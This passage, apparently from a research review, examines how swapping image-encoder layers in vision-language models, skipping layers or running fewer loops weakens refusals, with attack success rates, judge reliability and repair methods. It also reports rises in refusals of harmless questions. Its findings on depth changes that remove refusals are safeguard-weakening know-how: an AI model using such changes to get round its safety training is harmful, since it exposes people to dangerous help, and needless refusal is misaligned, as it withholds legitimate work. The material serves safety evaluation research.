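Judges can do much better on coherent answers. *Reading Scene States* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority vote of three people on 50 answers from a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B. They agreed on 92% of the answers, but the ASR was 72% by the automatic judge and 80% by the human majority. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six widely used evaluators on two human-labelled datasets and found that several, including StrongREJECT, performed strongly. The gap between that result and the 22% above suggests that a judge's reliability depends heavily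 on the answers it scores.

Harmfulness scores also depend on what counts as a successful attack. *JailMeter* (2026) requires an answer to be complete as well as responsive to the harmful intent. By that standard, the language-model judge from HarmBench, a common test suite, had an accuracy of 79.7% but a precision of only 52.7%, so nearly half of the answers it flagged were not successes. In the same comparison, Llama Guard tended to miss successful attacks. The human ratings of LLaVA-1.5 imply that Llama Guard both flags single letters and misses real harm.

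Changing the judge can change the results as much as changing the image layer. *MultiBreak* (2026) found a difference of about 30% between the ASRs from two recent safety judges on the same models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges' classifications of individual answers correlated only moderately. Clearer instructions may not fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a classification when the stated definition of safety differed from the one they had learned.

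### What to record at each layer

A better measurement would record separately whether the model refused and whether its answer was harmful, coherent and useful to a wrongdoer. *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025) already does some of this by reporting separate rates of refusal, harmful response and task completion. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives its judge separate labels for harmful answers, answers that neither refuse nor give harmful instructions, gibberish, and gibberish with harmful elements. At early exits, these labels would distinguish between an empty "yes", a broken sentence and a working set of instructions, all of which Llama Guard can put in one class.

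Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, shows why the counts for every class should be published. Eight general language models graded the same 900 answers as refusing, evasive, compliant or gibberish. Depending on the grader, the share of answers that did not refuse ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share that complied ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On another 900 answers, one grader found no compliance but still agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, because most of the answers were obvious refusals. The zero count for compliance reveals this failure, which an overall agreement figure alone would have hidden.

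Usefulness is the hardest of the four to score. *Token Buncher* (2025) instructs its judge to require coherence and to give short or uninformative answers a low harm score. That would lower the score of a bare "yes", but not of a fluent answer that is wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) tested evaluators on answers written to be factually invalid. Five existing methods counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful attacks, and the paper's own method still counted 42%.

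Discarding incoherent answers before computing the ASR doesn't solve the problem either. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) added increasing doses of a vector associated with misaligned behaviour to a model's hidden states, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. At the highest dose, the misalignment rate fell only because so few answers were still coherent, and all of those were misaligned.

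Something similar could easily happen with image layers. Suppose that 100 requests at layer 3 produce 80 garbled answers, 4 refusals and 16 harmful answers, while the same requests at layer 23 produce 70 refusals and 30 harmful answers. As a share of all requests, harmful answers fall from 30% at layer 23 to 16% at layer 3. As a share of coherent answers, they rise from 30% to 80%. The 16% measures how often the model produces a harmful answer, and the 80% measures how often it fails to refuse when its answer is coherent. Readers can calculate both from the full counts.

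The judge also needs checking separately at each layer, against human labels on a random sample of the answers it flagged and of those it passed. A check on answers from layer 23 alone would not measure the judge's error rates on answers from layer 3.

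## Why image features from another layer might weaken refusal

The swap experiments show that a model's answers can change with the image layer, but not why. Bachu and colleagues favour distribution shift as the explanation, in which features from a layer not used in training move the language model's hidden states away from the region where a harmful request triggers a refusal. If this is right, such features should weaken refusals whatever picture they come from, and refusals should return once the features resemble those used in training.

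The ICML abstract's phrase about harmful information hints at a different explanation. Read literally, it means that some encoder layers hold harmful content that the default layer lacks. If so, features from those layers should weaken refusal only when the picture is harmful.

Another possibility is that the language model can't use the earlier features. It would then lose information about the image, become less coherent, and get worse at everything, including refusing. In that case, refusals should fall at the exits where accuracy on ordinary questions falls, and hold steady at the others.

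### Harmful content in the encoder

The published trials come close to ruling out stored harm, because every picture was harmless and the written request never enters the image encoder.

There is a more general problem too. Each encoder layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and nothing else, so a later layer can lose information about the picture but can't gain any. If $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, then

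$$I(\text{image};\, z_9) \;\ge\; I(\text{image};\, z_{23})$$

Layer 9 may therefore hold details that layer 23 has discarded, but details of a city skyline are no more harmful than the skyline.

A weaker version of the idea could still be true. Features from certain layers might make the language model more likely to comply, for reasons unrelated to what the picture shows. That would be a form of distribution shift, and "harmful information" is a poor name for it. Testing the literal version would require harmful pictures, which these trials did not use.

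### What a lost picture can explain

The main evidence that LLaVA-1.5 understands images less well with features from earlier layers is that its VQA-v2 accuracy drops from 74.1% with late-layer features to 47.3% with middle-layer features and 24.8% with early-layer features.

By the inequality above, the early features contain all the information about the picture that the default features do, so the trouble must be that the projector and the language model can't use it in that form. Developers can build models that use other layers. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares shallow, middle and deep CLIP features by training LLaVA-style models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. Earlier work summarised in that paper found finer visual detail in the shallower layers and a closer match with the meaning of text in the deeper ones.

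If the model can't read the picture, that would explain much of what happens at the early exits. It gets about three quarters of the questions wrong, and even its correct answers might not depend on the picture, since some questions need only a yes or no and can be guessed. A score without any picture would settle this, but Bachu and colleagues don't give one. The broken sentences and the extra refusals of harmless questions also fit this explanation.

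It explains much less about the late exits. With features from late layers, the model still answered about three quarters of ordinary questions correctly, and at layers 19 and 22 it refused less often while describing the scenery in the picture.

Attack success rate also doesn't rise in proportion to the loss of accuracy. Accuracy falls by 27 points from late to middle exits and by another 22 from middle to early exits. Over the same two steps, attack success rate rises by 2 and then 30 points on AdvBench-COCO, and by 22 and then 5 points on the custom prompts. If losing information about the image caused the harmful answers, the same loss should have affected both sets more similarly, although Llama Guard's errors could explain some of the difference.

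A cleaner test would use layers whose features the model can interpret as accurately as those from the default layer. Such layers probably exist. *Seeing Before Answering* (2026) examined LLaVA-style models on image and video benchmarks and found that the default layer is not always the best, and that the best layers are often close together. If the model refused less often with features from a layer that gave equal or better accuracy, lost image information couldn't be the reason.

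### What an ordinary picture does to refusals

The best evidence for distribution shift comes from models running normally, with image features from the default layer. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on the 1,110 harmful requests in the VLSafe dataset. Each request comes with a harmless photograph that the model doesn't need in order to answer. The researchers then replaced the photograph with a blank image, added noise to it, replaced it with a written caption, or removed it. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama 3.1 judged unsafe.

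| Model | Photograph | Blank image | Noisy photograph | Caption only | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

A caption left refusals almost intact, although it conveys much of what the photograph shows, while a blank image removed more than half of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The harm therefore comes more from the presence of image vectors than from their content. The request-only runs also count against the simplest version of the lost-picture explanation, because the models had no visual content there and refused most often. So if an unreadable picture weakens refusal, it must do so by disturbing the language model, and not just by leaving out visual content.

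The size of the effect depends on the requests. On 330 prompts that already contained jailbreak tricks, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 21.5% of the time with a photograph and 12.7% with the request alone. That is a gap of 9 points, compared with 60 on VLSafe.

The VLSafe result suggests that the default layer's attack success rate, which is missing from the early-exit results for LLaVA-1.5, could be high. The 61.5% can't be used in its place because the requests and the judge were different. But if attaching a photograph already removes most refusals at layer 23, much of the harm recorded at late exits may come from having any picture attached, and only the rest from the change of layer.

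The distribution-shift account also needs adjusting for this model. LLaVA-1.5 learned to refuse from text, so image features from layer 23 were already outside the conditions in which it learned. An early exit would move it further from those conditions.

### Measuring the shift in hidden states

To look for the shift directly, Liu, Shang and colleagues took the language model's hidden state for the last input token and plotted its two main directions of variation. Inputs with an image formed one cluster and text-only inputs another. On its own, this shows little, since almost any consistent change to the input would separate the clusters. Reversing the shift is a stronger test. Let $h_o$ be the hidden state with the original picture, $h_c$ the state with a meaningless picture and $h_t$ the state with text alone. The corrected state is

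$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Calculated separately for each request, the correction cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.5% to 3.2%.

That result is partly circular. If the input picture is the meaningless one, then $h_o = h_c$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the corrected state is exactly $h_t$, the hidden state of a text-only request, which is why the model refuses. A second version of the method avoids most of this problem by using one direction for the whole dataset, and it still cut the unsafe rate to 5.4%. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell only from 68.0% to 65.9%, so the correction didn't work by breaking the model. A shift that is similar across requests therefore seems to cause much of the damage in LLaVA-1.5.

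Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, asked which way the hidden states move. Using LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, they paired each request and picture with a text version that had a caption instead of the picture. For each layer of the language model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether a request is safe. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 90% for probes trained and tested on text, but about 65% for probes trained and tested on inputs with pictures. When tested on inputs with pictures, the text-trained probes classified about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

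They also computed a safety direction $s$, the average hidden state for safe text requests minus the average for unsafe ones, and compared it with the shift in hidden states caused by adding a picture. The cosine similarity between the two (1 would mean the same direction) was above 0.7 for requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also moved the hidden states towards the safe side.

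Zou and colleagues sorted the requests by outcome before comparing them, so the similarity scores show an association, not a cause. Their correction, which removes only the part of the shift that lies along $s$, is better evidence of cause. With pictures of written text, it reduced LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on the MM-SafetyBench benchmark from 69.3% to 39.7%. With ordinary generated pictures, the rate before correction was 45.4%, already below the 49.2% for text alone, and the correction lowered it to 38.0%. So on that benchmark, a picture doesn't always weaken refusals, and the correction does more than undo the picture's effect.

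The same measurement would work for early exits. If $h(e_l)$ is the language model's hidden state when it receives features from encoder layer $l$, with the request held fixed, the movement towards the safe side is

$$d_l = \frac{\left(h(e_l) - h(e_L)\right)\cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert}$$

If the kind of distribution shift that Zou and colleagues describe weakens refusal, $d_l$ should be larger for requests that the model stops refusing at layer $l$ than for requests it still refuses. Removing the movement that $d_l$ measures should then restore the refusals. Without a measurement like this, the claim that the features are "unfamiliar" is too vague to test, because any pattern of refusals across the layers would fit it.

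Safety training can move hidden states toward refusal. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured hidden states along an axis from compliance to refusal. After VisionReasoner-7B was fine-tuned, the average position of harmful requests to locate things in pictures rose from 0.08 to 0.49, while that of harmless ones rose only from 0.04 to 0.11. For Bachu and colleagues' explanation to hold, much of this shift would have to disappear when the image features come from another encoder layer, which needs a separate test.

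### Newer models can react the other way

Recent evidence suggests that the shift is not a general property of vision-language models. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 recent models on 472 harmful requests. Adding a blank image changed the refusal rate by less than 4 percentage points in seven of them. The largest drop was from 79.2% to 71.8%, in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with a blank image (95.6%) than without one (85.6%). All 10 models refused more often with an ordinary photograph than with a blank image, by 0.2 to 5.7 points. This fits the idea that unusual inputs weaken refusal, but the differences are small.

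In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a blank image made several models more cautious. It lowered attack success by 5 to 18 points on a set of harmful requests, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of these harmless questions rose from 12% to 63%, while its refusals of plainly neutral instructions stayed at 2%. The effect reversed in two open models, and three others showed no increase in refusals of harmless questions.

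The added length of the input didn't cause the extra refusals with blank images, at least in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model refused 54% of the borderline questions when given only the text, and 73% to 86% when blank images were added. When Zhang and colleagues instead padded the text with neutral filler to match the number of tokens in the images, it refused 47% to 54%.

An irrelevant change to the input can make a model more or less likely to refuse, and the effect is greatest for requests near the boundary between answering and refusing. This could explain why swapping to a neighbouring encoder layer removes some refusals and leaves others unchanged. In other work from 2025, members of the Riverside group found that changing the structure of a prompt can also weaken refusals, which again suggests that safety training is tied to the usual form of the input. But distribution shift alone doesn't predict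 that early features will make a model less safe. That prediction also requires knowing whether the features make the model more or less likely to refuse.

### The missing controls

Four controls would help distinguish between the explanations if they used the same requests and judge as the early exits. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Control | Distribution shift | Harm stored in certain layers | Unreadable picture |
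|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Refusals stay high | Refusals stay high | Refusals stay high if only a garbled picture does damage |
| Blank image, at each exit layer | Refusals still vary by layer | No variation by layer | Little variation, unless the features disrupt the model generally |
| Random vectors of matched size | Refusals change | No loss of refusals | Refusals fall and answers become less coherent |
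| Projector retrained for layer $l$ | Refusals return to the default-layer rate | Refusals stay low | Refusals return as far as accuracy does |

As described above, researchers have run the no-image and blank-image controls at the default layer. A limited search found no study that ran any of the four controls at other exit layers and measured refusals. Bachu and colleagues report none of the four.

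A proper test with random vectors would replace the projected image vectors themselves. Noisy photographs are not a substitute, because the noise passes through the encoder and the language model still receives the output of the layer it was trained on. Matching only the length of the image vectors may not be enough, since random vectors could still be far stranger than anything a real layer produces. Matching the average and spread of each coordinate would make the comparison fairer.

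Retraining the projector would be the most informative control. The encoder and language model would stay frozen while the projector learned to caption harmless pictures from, say, layer-9 features, with no refusal examples in the training data. If accuracy recovered but refusals didn't, an unreadable picture couldn't be the whole explanation. If both recovered, that would be evidence against the stored-harm explanation, but it wouldn't show whether distribution shift or an unreadable picture had weakened refusal.

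The models that Chen and colleagues trained on different CLIP layers come closest to this control, but they studied usefulness rather than refusal. LLaVA-style training normally updates the language model as well, so a refusal test on such models would not isolate the projector's effect. Training the projector alone would repeat the first stage of LLaVA-1.5's training. The other three controls need no training.

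## Models that skip layers or combine image layers by design

Bachu and colleagues manually changed which image-encoder layer supplied the image features. Two kinds of existing system resemble this setup. Some language models skip some of their own layers to save computation, and some vision-language models combine features from several image-encoder layers. Models that skip layers give more harmful answers, although part of the increase comes from a general drop in refusals. There is almost no evidence on the safety of models that combine image layers, and their training makes them different from a model whose image layer has been swapped.

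### How a language model skips layers

A language model normally runs every layer for every token. FlexiDepth, which Luo, Wang and Yan (2025) introduced in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, lets Llama-3-8B-Instruct skip some of the last 16 of its 32 layers, and the choice varies from token to token. At each of these layers a small network, the router, gives the token's hidden state $x$ a score $g$ between 0 and 1. If $u$ is the state after the layer's attention step and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold, the layer puts out

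$$x' = \begin{cases} g \cdot \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(u)) + u & \text{if } g > \tau \\ (1-g) \cdot A(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x & \text{if } g \le \tau \end{cases}$$

FFN is the layer's own feed-forward network. $A$ is an adapter that replaces the skipped layer, and is a feed-forward network with a sixteenth of the usual inner width. A skipped layer still computes the token's keys and values, which later tokens use to attend to that token.

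Luo and colleagues kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained only the routers and adapters on Tulu-v2, a public collection of instruction dialogues, with a penalty for each layer used. With 8 layers skipped, the model's average score on six benchmarks was 100.7% of the original model's, but none of the benchmarks tests refusal. The same group's *DiffSkip* (2025) always runs the attention step and skips only the feed-forward step. Its average was 91.3% of the original model's on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

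### More harmful answers, and fewer refusals of some harmless requests

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) measured how skipping layers affects safety. The study uses only text, so it bears on whether safety training survives a change in computation in general, but provides no direct evidence about image features. A judge called WildGuard classified the answers. WildJailbreak contains requests wrapped in jailbreak tactics, along with harmless requests in a similar style. HarmBench-HJ combines HarmBench's harmful requests with human-written jailbreaks. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

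| Model | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | HarmBench, harmful answers | HarmBench-HJ, harmful answers | WildJailbreak, harmless requests refused | XSTest, safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.33 | 3.77 | 9.00 | 21.88 | 4.40 |
| FlexiDepth | 41.67 | 11.95 | 55.44 | 5.47 | 12.00 |
| DiffSkip | 31.25 | 11.95 | 45.56 | 7.81 | 12.00 |
| SafeDepth | 30.21 | 5.72 | 25.25 | 8.59 | 4.00 |

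On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth gave five times as many harmful answers as the full model, but it also refused only a quarter as many harmless requests. Part of the gap may therefore be a general loss of willingness to refuse. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate this from a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that get a safe response, $F$ the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. Then

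$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request. If it only became more or less willing to refuse, $H$ and $F$ would both change while $d'$ stayed the same.

On WildJailbreak, $d'$ is about 2.2 for the full model and 1.8 for FlexiDepth. The published percentages fit test sets of 96 harmful and 128 harmless requests, which are so small that the difference could easily be noise. Most of the rise on this benchmark is therefore consistent with a model that refuses less overall. On the plain requests, however, taking $H$ from HarmBench and $F$ from XSTest, $d'$ drops from about 3.5 to 2.4, well beyond sampling error, because FlexiDepth made more mistakes of both kinds. Skipping layers did make the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the headline comparison of 8.33% with 41.67% is a poor measure of how much worse.

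DiffSkip's figures are less reliable because 91.67% of its WildJailbreak answers fell into repetitive loops, and its average answer ran almost to the 1,024-token limit. A judge's verdict on such text may have little to do with whether the answer would help anyone. FlexiDepth looped in only 4.17% of its answers.

### Is the extra training to blame?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless, so the training on Tulu-v2 is a confound. Li and Harris report a good check on this, though for another purpose. They made the trained FlexiDepth model run every layer for every token, and harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell to 7.6%, slightly below the full Llama model's 8.33%. This is roughly what one would expect, since the original weights never changed, and it rules out lasting damage to the rest of the model. XSTest refusals also fell, to 7.2%, but stayed above the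 full model's 4.4%, perhaps because FlexiDepth multiplies the feed-forward output by the router's score.

The check doesn't rule out that the adapters themselves make the model more compliant. When FlexiDepth skips a layer, it runs an adapter in its place, trained to imitate the answers in Tulu-v2. If most of those answers are helpful replies, the adapters may push the model towards complying, which is a separate problem from losing the original layer. The router's training may also be a poor fit for safety, because it rewarded good predictions and low computation on ordinary dialogues and so did little to preserve layers that matter mainly for refusing.

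The version tested may also differ from the published one, because Luo and colleagues write on the download page for *FlexiDepth-Llama-3-8B-Instruct* that they have since updated the training method.

### Reading the request and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole request (prefill) and then writes the answer token by token (decoding). FlexiDepth skips layers in both phases. To find out which phase matters, Li and Harris restored all the skipped layers in one phase at a time.

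| When every layer runs | WildJailbreak, harmful answers (%) | HarmBench, harmful answers (%) | XSTest, safe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never forced (FlexiDepth as trained) | 41.67 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| While reading the request | 9.6 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
| While writing the answer | 36.4 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| In both phases | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Restoring every layer while the model reads the prompt gives nearly all the benefit for harmful requests, which would make sense if the model largely determines how to treat a request before it writes the first word. But restoring the layers only for this phase also raised the refusal rate on safe questions to 27.6%, far above that of either the full model or FlexiDepth. A model that reads at full depth and writes at reduced depth seems to be badly calibrated in a different way, so running every layer for the prompt and saving computation on the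 answer would not fully solve the problem.

These tests restore many layers together, so the improvement could come simply from the added computation. Li and Harris therefore restored one layer at a time, from layer 17 to layer 32, leaving FlexiDepth's other choices in place. Each restored layer adds the same amount of computation per token that had skipped it, so the total is smaller for layers that few tokens had skipped. Restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 during reading cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring layer 18 only during writing had no effect.

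The baseline harmful-answer rate is 50.0% in this test and 41.67% in the main comparison, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 32 requests. If that is the sample size, harmful answers fell from 16 to 7 at layer 18 and changed by only one at layer 23. The large drops are probably real, but a ranking of all 16 layers from this test would be mostly noise.

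Li and Harris also report that restoring some layers increased the rate of harmful answers, so running more layers isn't always safer. A layer restored to a network that still skips others receives input it would never receive in the full network, so restoring it may not help.

Skipping a single layer rarely changes the outcome for a particular request. In a paired test that counted only cases where two judges agreed, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of request and layer, while the model still refused in another 170.

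### Training a router to keep refusals

Li and Harris's repair, SafeDepth, also leaves Llama's weights fixed, but it allows skipping at all 32 layers and gives its router the layer number and the current phase as well as the hidden state. Before training the router, Li and Harris trained each adapter to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces.

In the first stage, the router and adapters learn together on Tulu-v2. The loss combines the error in predicting the next token, the difference from the full model's predictions, and the share of layers used:

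$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{comp}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$$

Safety enters only in the second stage. An unsafe answer doesn't reveal which of the thousands of routing choices caused it, so Li and Harris search for the cause. For a request that got an unsafe answer, they reverse the choice at one layer for all the prompt's tokens and generate the answer again. If the new answer is safe, they go back to the original route and try reversing the choice for one token at a time at that layer. They test changes in both directions, from skipping to running and from running to skipping, and they try small combinations when no single change works. For each request, the router then learns to score the successful changes above the others:

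$$-\log \frac{\sum_{G \in \text{successful}} \exp S(G)}{\sum_{G \in \text{tested}} \exp S(G)}$$

$S(G)$ is the router's score for a change $G$. Another term protects routes that already give safe and useful answers. In normal use, the router applies what it has learned, without a judge or a search.

The second stage reduced the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 46.8% to 30.21%, and the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model refused from 15.2% to 4.0%. The improvement over FlexiDepth on WildJailbreak is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second stage used other requests from the same dataset for training and because SafeDepth's rate differs from DiffSkip's by probably one request out of 96. HarmBench-HJ is the better test because it was not used in training. On it, SafeDepth's rate of harmful answers was 25.25%, compared with 55.44% for FlexiDepth and 9.00% for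 the full model.

SafeDepth's $d'$ is about 3.3 on the plain requests, close to the full model's, and 1.9 on WildJailbreak, hardly better than FlexiDepth's. The repair therefore seems to restore the distinction between plainly harmful and harmless requests but to do much less for disguised ones. SafeDepth's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell from 66.95% to 58.79%, while FlexiDepth's fell only to 65.52%.

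### Reducing depth without adding weights

The worry about trained adapters doesn't arise in a *recurrent-depth* model, which applies the same block of layers several times, each time called a loop. The operator can choose the number of loops when running the model. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested two families of these models on 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They changed no weights and discarded repetitive answers before computing the rates.

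Cutting Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four loops to two raised the share of harmful requests it actually helped with from 3.8% to 20.5%. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 77.5% to 69.2%, and 99.2% of its answers to harmful requests passed the quality filter. Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from 4.6% to 6.2%, so a general unwillingness to refuse can't explain the result. This is cleaner evidence that reduced depth can weaken refusal by itself than the FlexiDepth comparison. The effect was smaller in the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, where the same cut raised the rate from 3.5% to 5.4%, and the rate rose sharply, to 34.4%, only with a single loop.

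An ordinary model behaves differently when it runs with only some of its layers. With half its layers, Qwen3-1.7B became useless but not more compliant. It solved 0.8% of the maths problems, and the judge counted 94% of its answers to harmful requests and 98% of its answers to harmless ones as refusals.

Removing layers can also destroy other abilities before refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted between 12.5% and 25% of the layers in four small language models. None kept more than 7% of its score in mathematics or function calling (producing correctly formed requests to other software). On a balanced test of refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones, the models kept between 29% and 64% of their advantage over chance. Refusal seems most vulnerable in models designed to stay fluent with fewer layers, because they can still give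 useful answers.

Earlier work linked safety to particular layers. *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models* (2023) proposed intervening on one layer at a time and measuring how much the model's output scores changed. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that answers decoded from earlier layers could be harmful even when the full model refused. Safety can also depend on which parts of a layer are removed while the model is running. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B-chat refused at a rate of 0.38 under a standard pruning method and 0.57 under one designed to spare the parts that matter for safety, with the same share pruned.

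Training at several depths can prevent this loss of safety. Azizi and colleagues repeated their safety training with the number of loops chosen at random. In Huginn-0125, a model built for about 32 loops, the rate of harmful help then stayed at or below 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32, compared with a maximum of 19.4% after standard safety training. Accuracy at full depth didn't fall.

### Vision-language models with several image layers

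Developers train some vision-language models from the start to use several image layers. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision combines the image encoder's final output with the outputs of layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31. It joins the six 1,280-number vectors for each patch into one vector of 7,680 numbers, then projects that vector to the language model's width. Dense Connector, a 2024 add-on for LLaVA-style models, joins or adds features from several encoder layers before the projector. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, from 2025, uses DeepStack, in which small separate networks convert features from three encoder layers. The model then adds the converted features to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, at the positions that hold the image.

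None of these models faces a distribution shift merely because it uses an intermediate layer. The projector and the other trained parts have adapted to those features, and any later safety training with images includes them too. But this doesn't prepare a model for every use of the same layer. Suppose that a model joins the features $e_a$ and $e_b$ from two layers and applies a linear projector $W$. The projector amounts to one matrix for each layer:

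$$W \begin{bmatrix} e_a \\ e_b \end{bmatrix} = W_a e_a + W_b e_b$$

Training fits $W_a$ to layer $a$ and $W_b$ to layer $b$. Replacing $e_b$ with $e_a$ produces $W_b e_a$, which never occurred in training, even though layer $a$ was used for every image. Leaving out either layer also departs from training, where the language model always received the sum.

This complicates the Llama 3.2 Vision results, in which few answers were harmful except at some early exits. Bachu and colleagues define the swap for a model whose projector takes a single layer's features, and they justify it by noting that the encoder's layers all have the same width. In Llama 3.2 Vision, one layer supplies only a sixth of the numbers the projector expects, and the definition doesn't specify what should fill the rest. If a swap replaced only the final layer's share, the other five parts would still carry their usual features,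 and a low rate of harmful answers would be unsurprising. If it filled all six parts with the same features, five or six of the parts would hold features from the wrong layer.

Llama 3.2 Vision also processes images differently from LLaVA-1.5, which puts image vectors in the same sequence as the words. Llama 3.2 Vision instead uses separate cross-attention layers to bring image features into the text processing, and Meta kept the original language model's weights fixed while training these layers. This may better protect the model's text-based refusals from strange image features. The separate route for image information, exposure to several layers, and safety training with images could each help explain the low rates.

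A direct test would give the same safety training to two models that differ only in whether they use one image layer or several, then compare their refusals. There seems to be no published test of this kind, nor one of a vision-language model whose encoder was built to exit early. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with a blank image, as described earlier, which suggests that using several image layers doesn't have to weaken refusal, but that study didn't vary the layers.

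The closest evidence on changes made for deployment is about compression. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing individual weights degraded a model's refusals, with a sharp change as the share of weights removed rose from 30% to 50%. Storing the weights at lower precision preserved refusals better. Neither method changes which image layer the language model receives.

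### Who can change the layers

The developer chooses the image layers before training and can repeat the safety training after changing them.

A company optimising a finished model for deployment could also stop the image encoder early, but in LLaVA-1.5 this would save very little computation. The encoder's 23 layers hold about 0.3 billion weights and process 577 vectors. Vicuna's layers hold about 6.5 billion weights and process roughly 616 vectors for a short question. Computation is roughly proportional to weights times vectors, so the encoder accounts for about 4% of the computation before the first word of the answer, and stopping at layer 12 would save about 2%. The incentive would be stronger in models that shorten the image sequence before it reaches the language model.

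Skipping layers in the language model could bring larger savings, but released methods don't yet achieve them reliably. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) tested FlexiDepth's official 8-billion-parameter configuration with its own training settings. The model ran 89.18% of its layers on average but took 1.94% longer per token than when it ran them all, because routing itself takes time. Harmful answers also increase computation because they are longer than refusals. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth's complete answers took 78% more matrix computation than the full model's, and even SafeDepth's took 35% more.

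This probably explains why there is little sign of such models in public services. According to *vSkipper* (2026), the software that companies use to serve language models normally runs every layer. The released skipping methods, such as FlexiDepth, need specialised code. FlexiDepth's download page showed 21 downloads in the previous month and no hosting company offering the model. Layer skipping could become more common, because vSkipper is a method for adding it to standard serving software. Recurrent-depth models are closer to the practical risk because their number of loops is an ordinary setting, which an operator can lower to save money without changing the weights.

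Someone who runs an open model can change which image layer it uses or rewrite the code to skip language-model layers. Users of a hosted model cannot do either, but they could receive less safe answers if the operator made either change and then checked only accuracy and speed.

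## Where the language model recognises harm and where it refuses

When Li and Harris restored FlexiDepth's last layer, the model gave just as many harmful answers. This counts against the idea that the last few layers of a language model determine whether it refuses. But FlexiDepth was still skipping other layers in that test, so better evidence has to come from models that run all their layers.

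Disabling part of a layer tests whether refusals depend on it, whereas reading its hidden states shows only that a signal about harm or refusal is present, not that the model uses it. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 97.9% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench without any of the usual refusal phrases. Yet information about harm had reached the model's output, because a linear probe could tell harmful from harmless inputs of the same format 97.0% of the time using only the scores that the model gave to each possible first token of its answer.

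### Reading apology words layer by layer

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for the layer where a refusal begins to form. They used the language model's vocabulary head, which converts the last hidden state into a score for every token, and softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. All layers have the same width, so they could also apply the head to an intermediate layer's hidden state to estimate roughly what the next word would be if the model stopped there.

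Let $H_j$ be the hidden state of the last input token after layer $j$, and $W$ the vocabulary head. The probability of token $x$ at that layer, and its gain over the layer before, are

$$P_j(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W H_j)_x, \qquad D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

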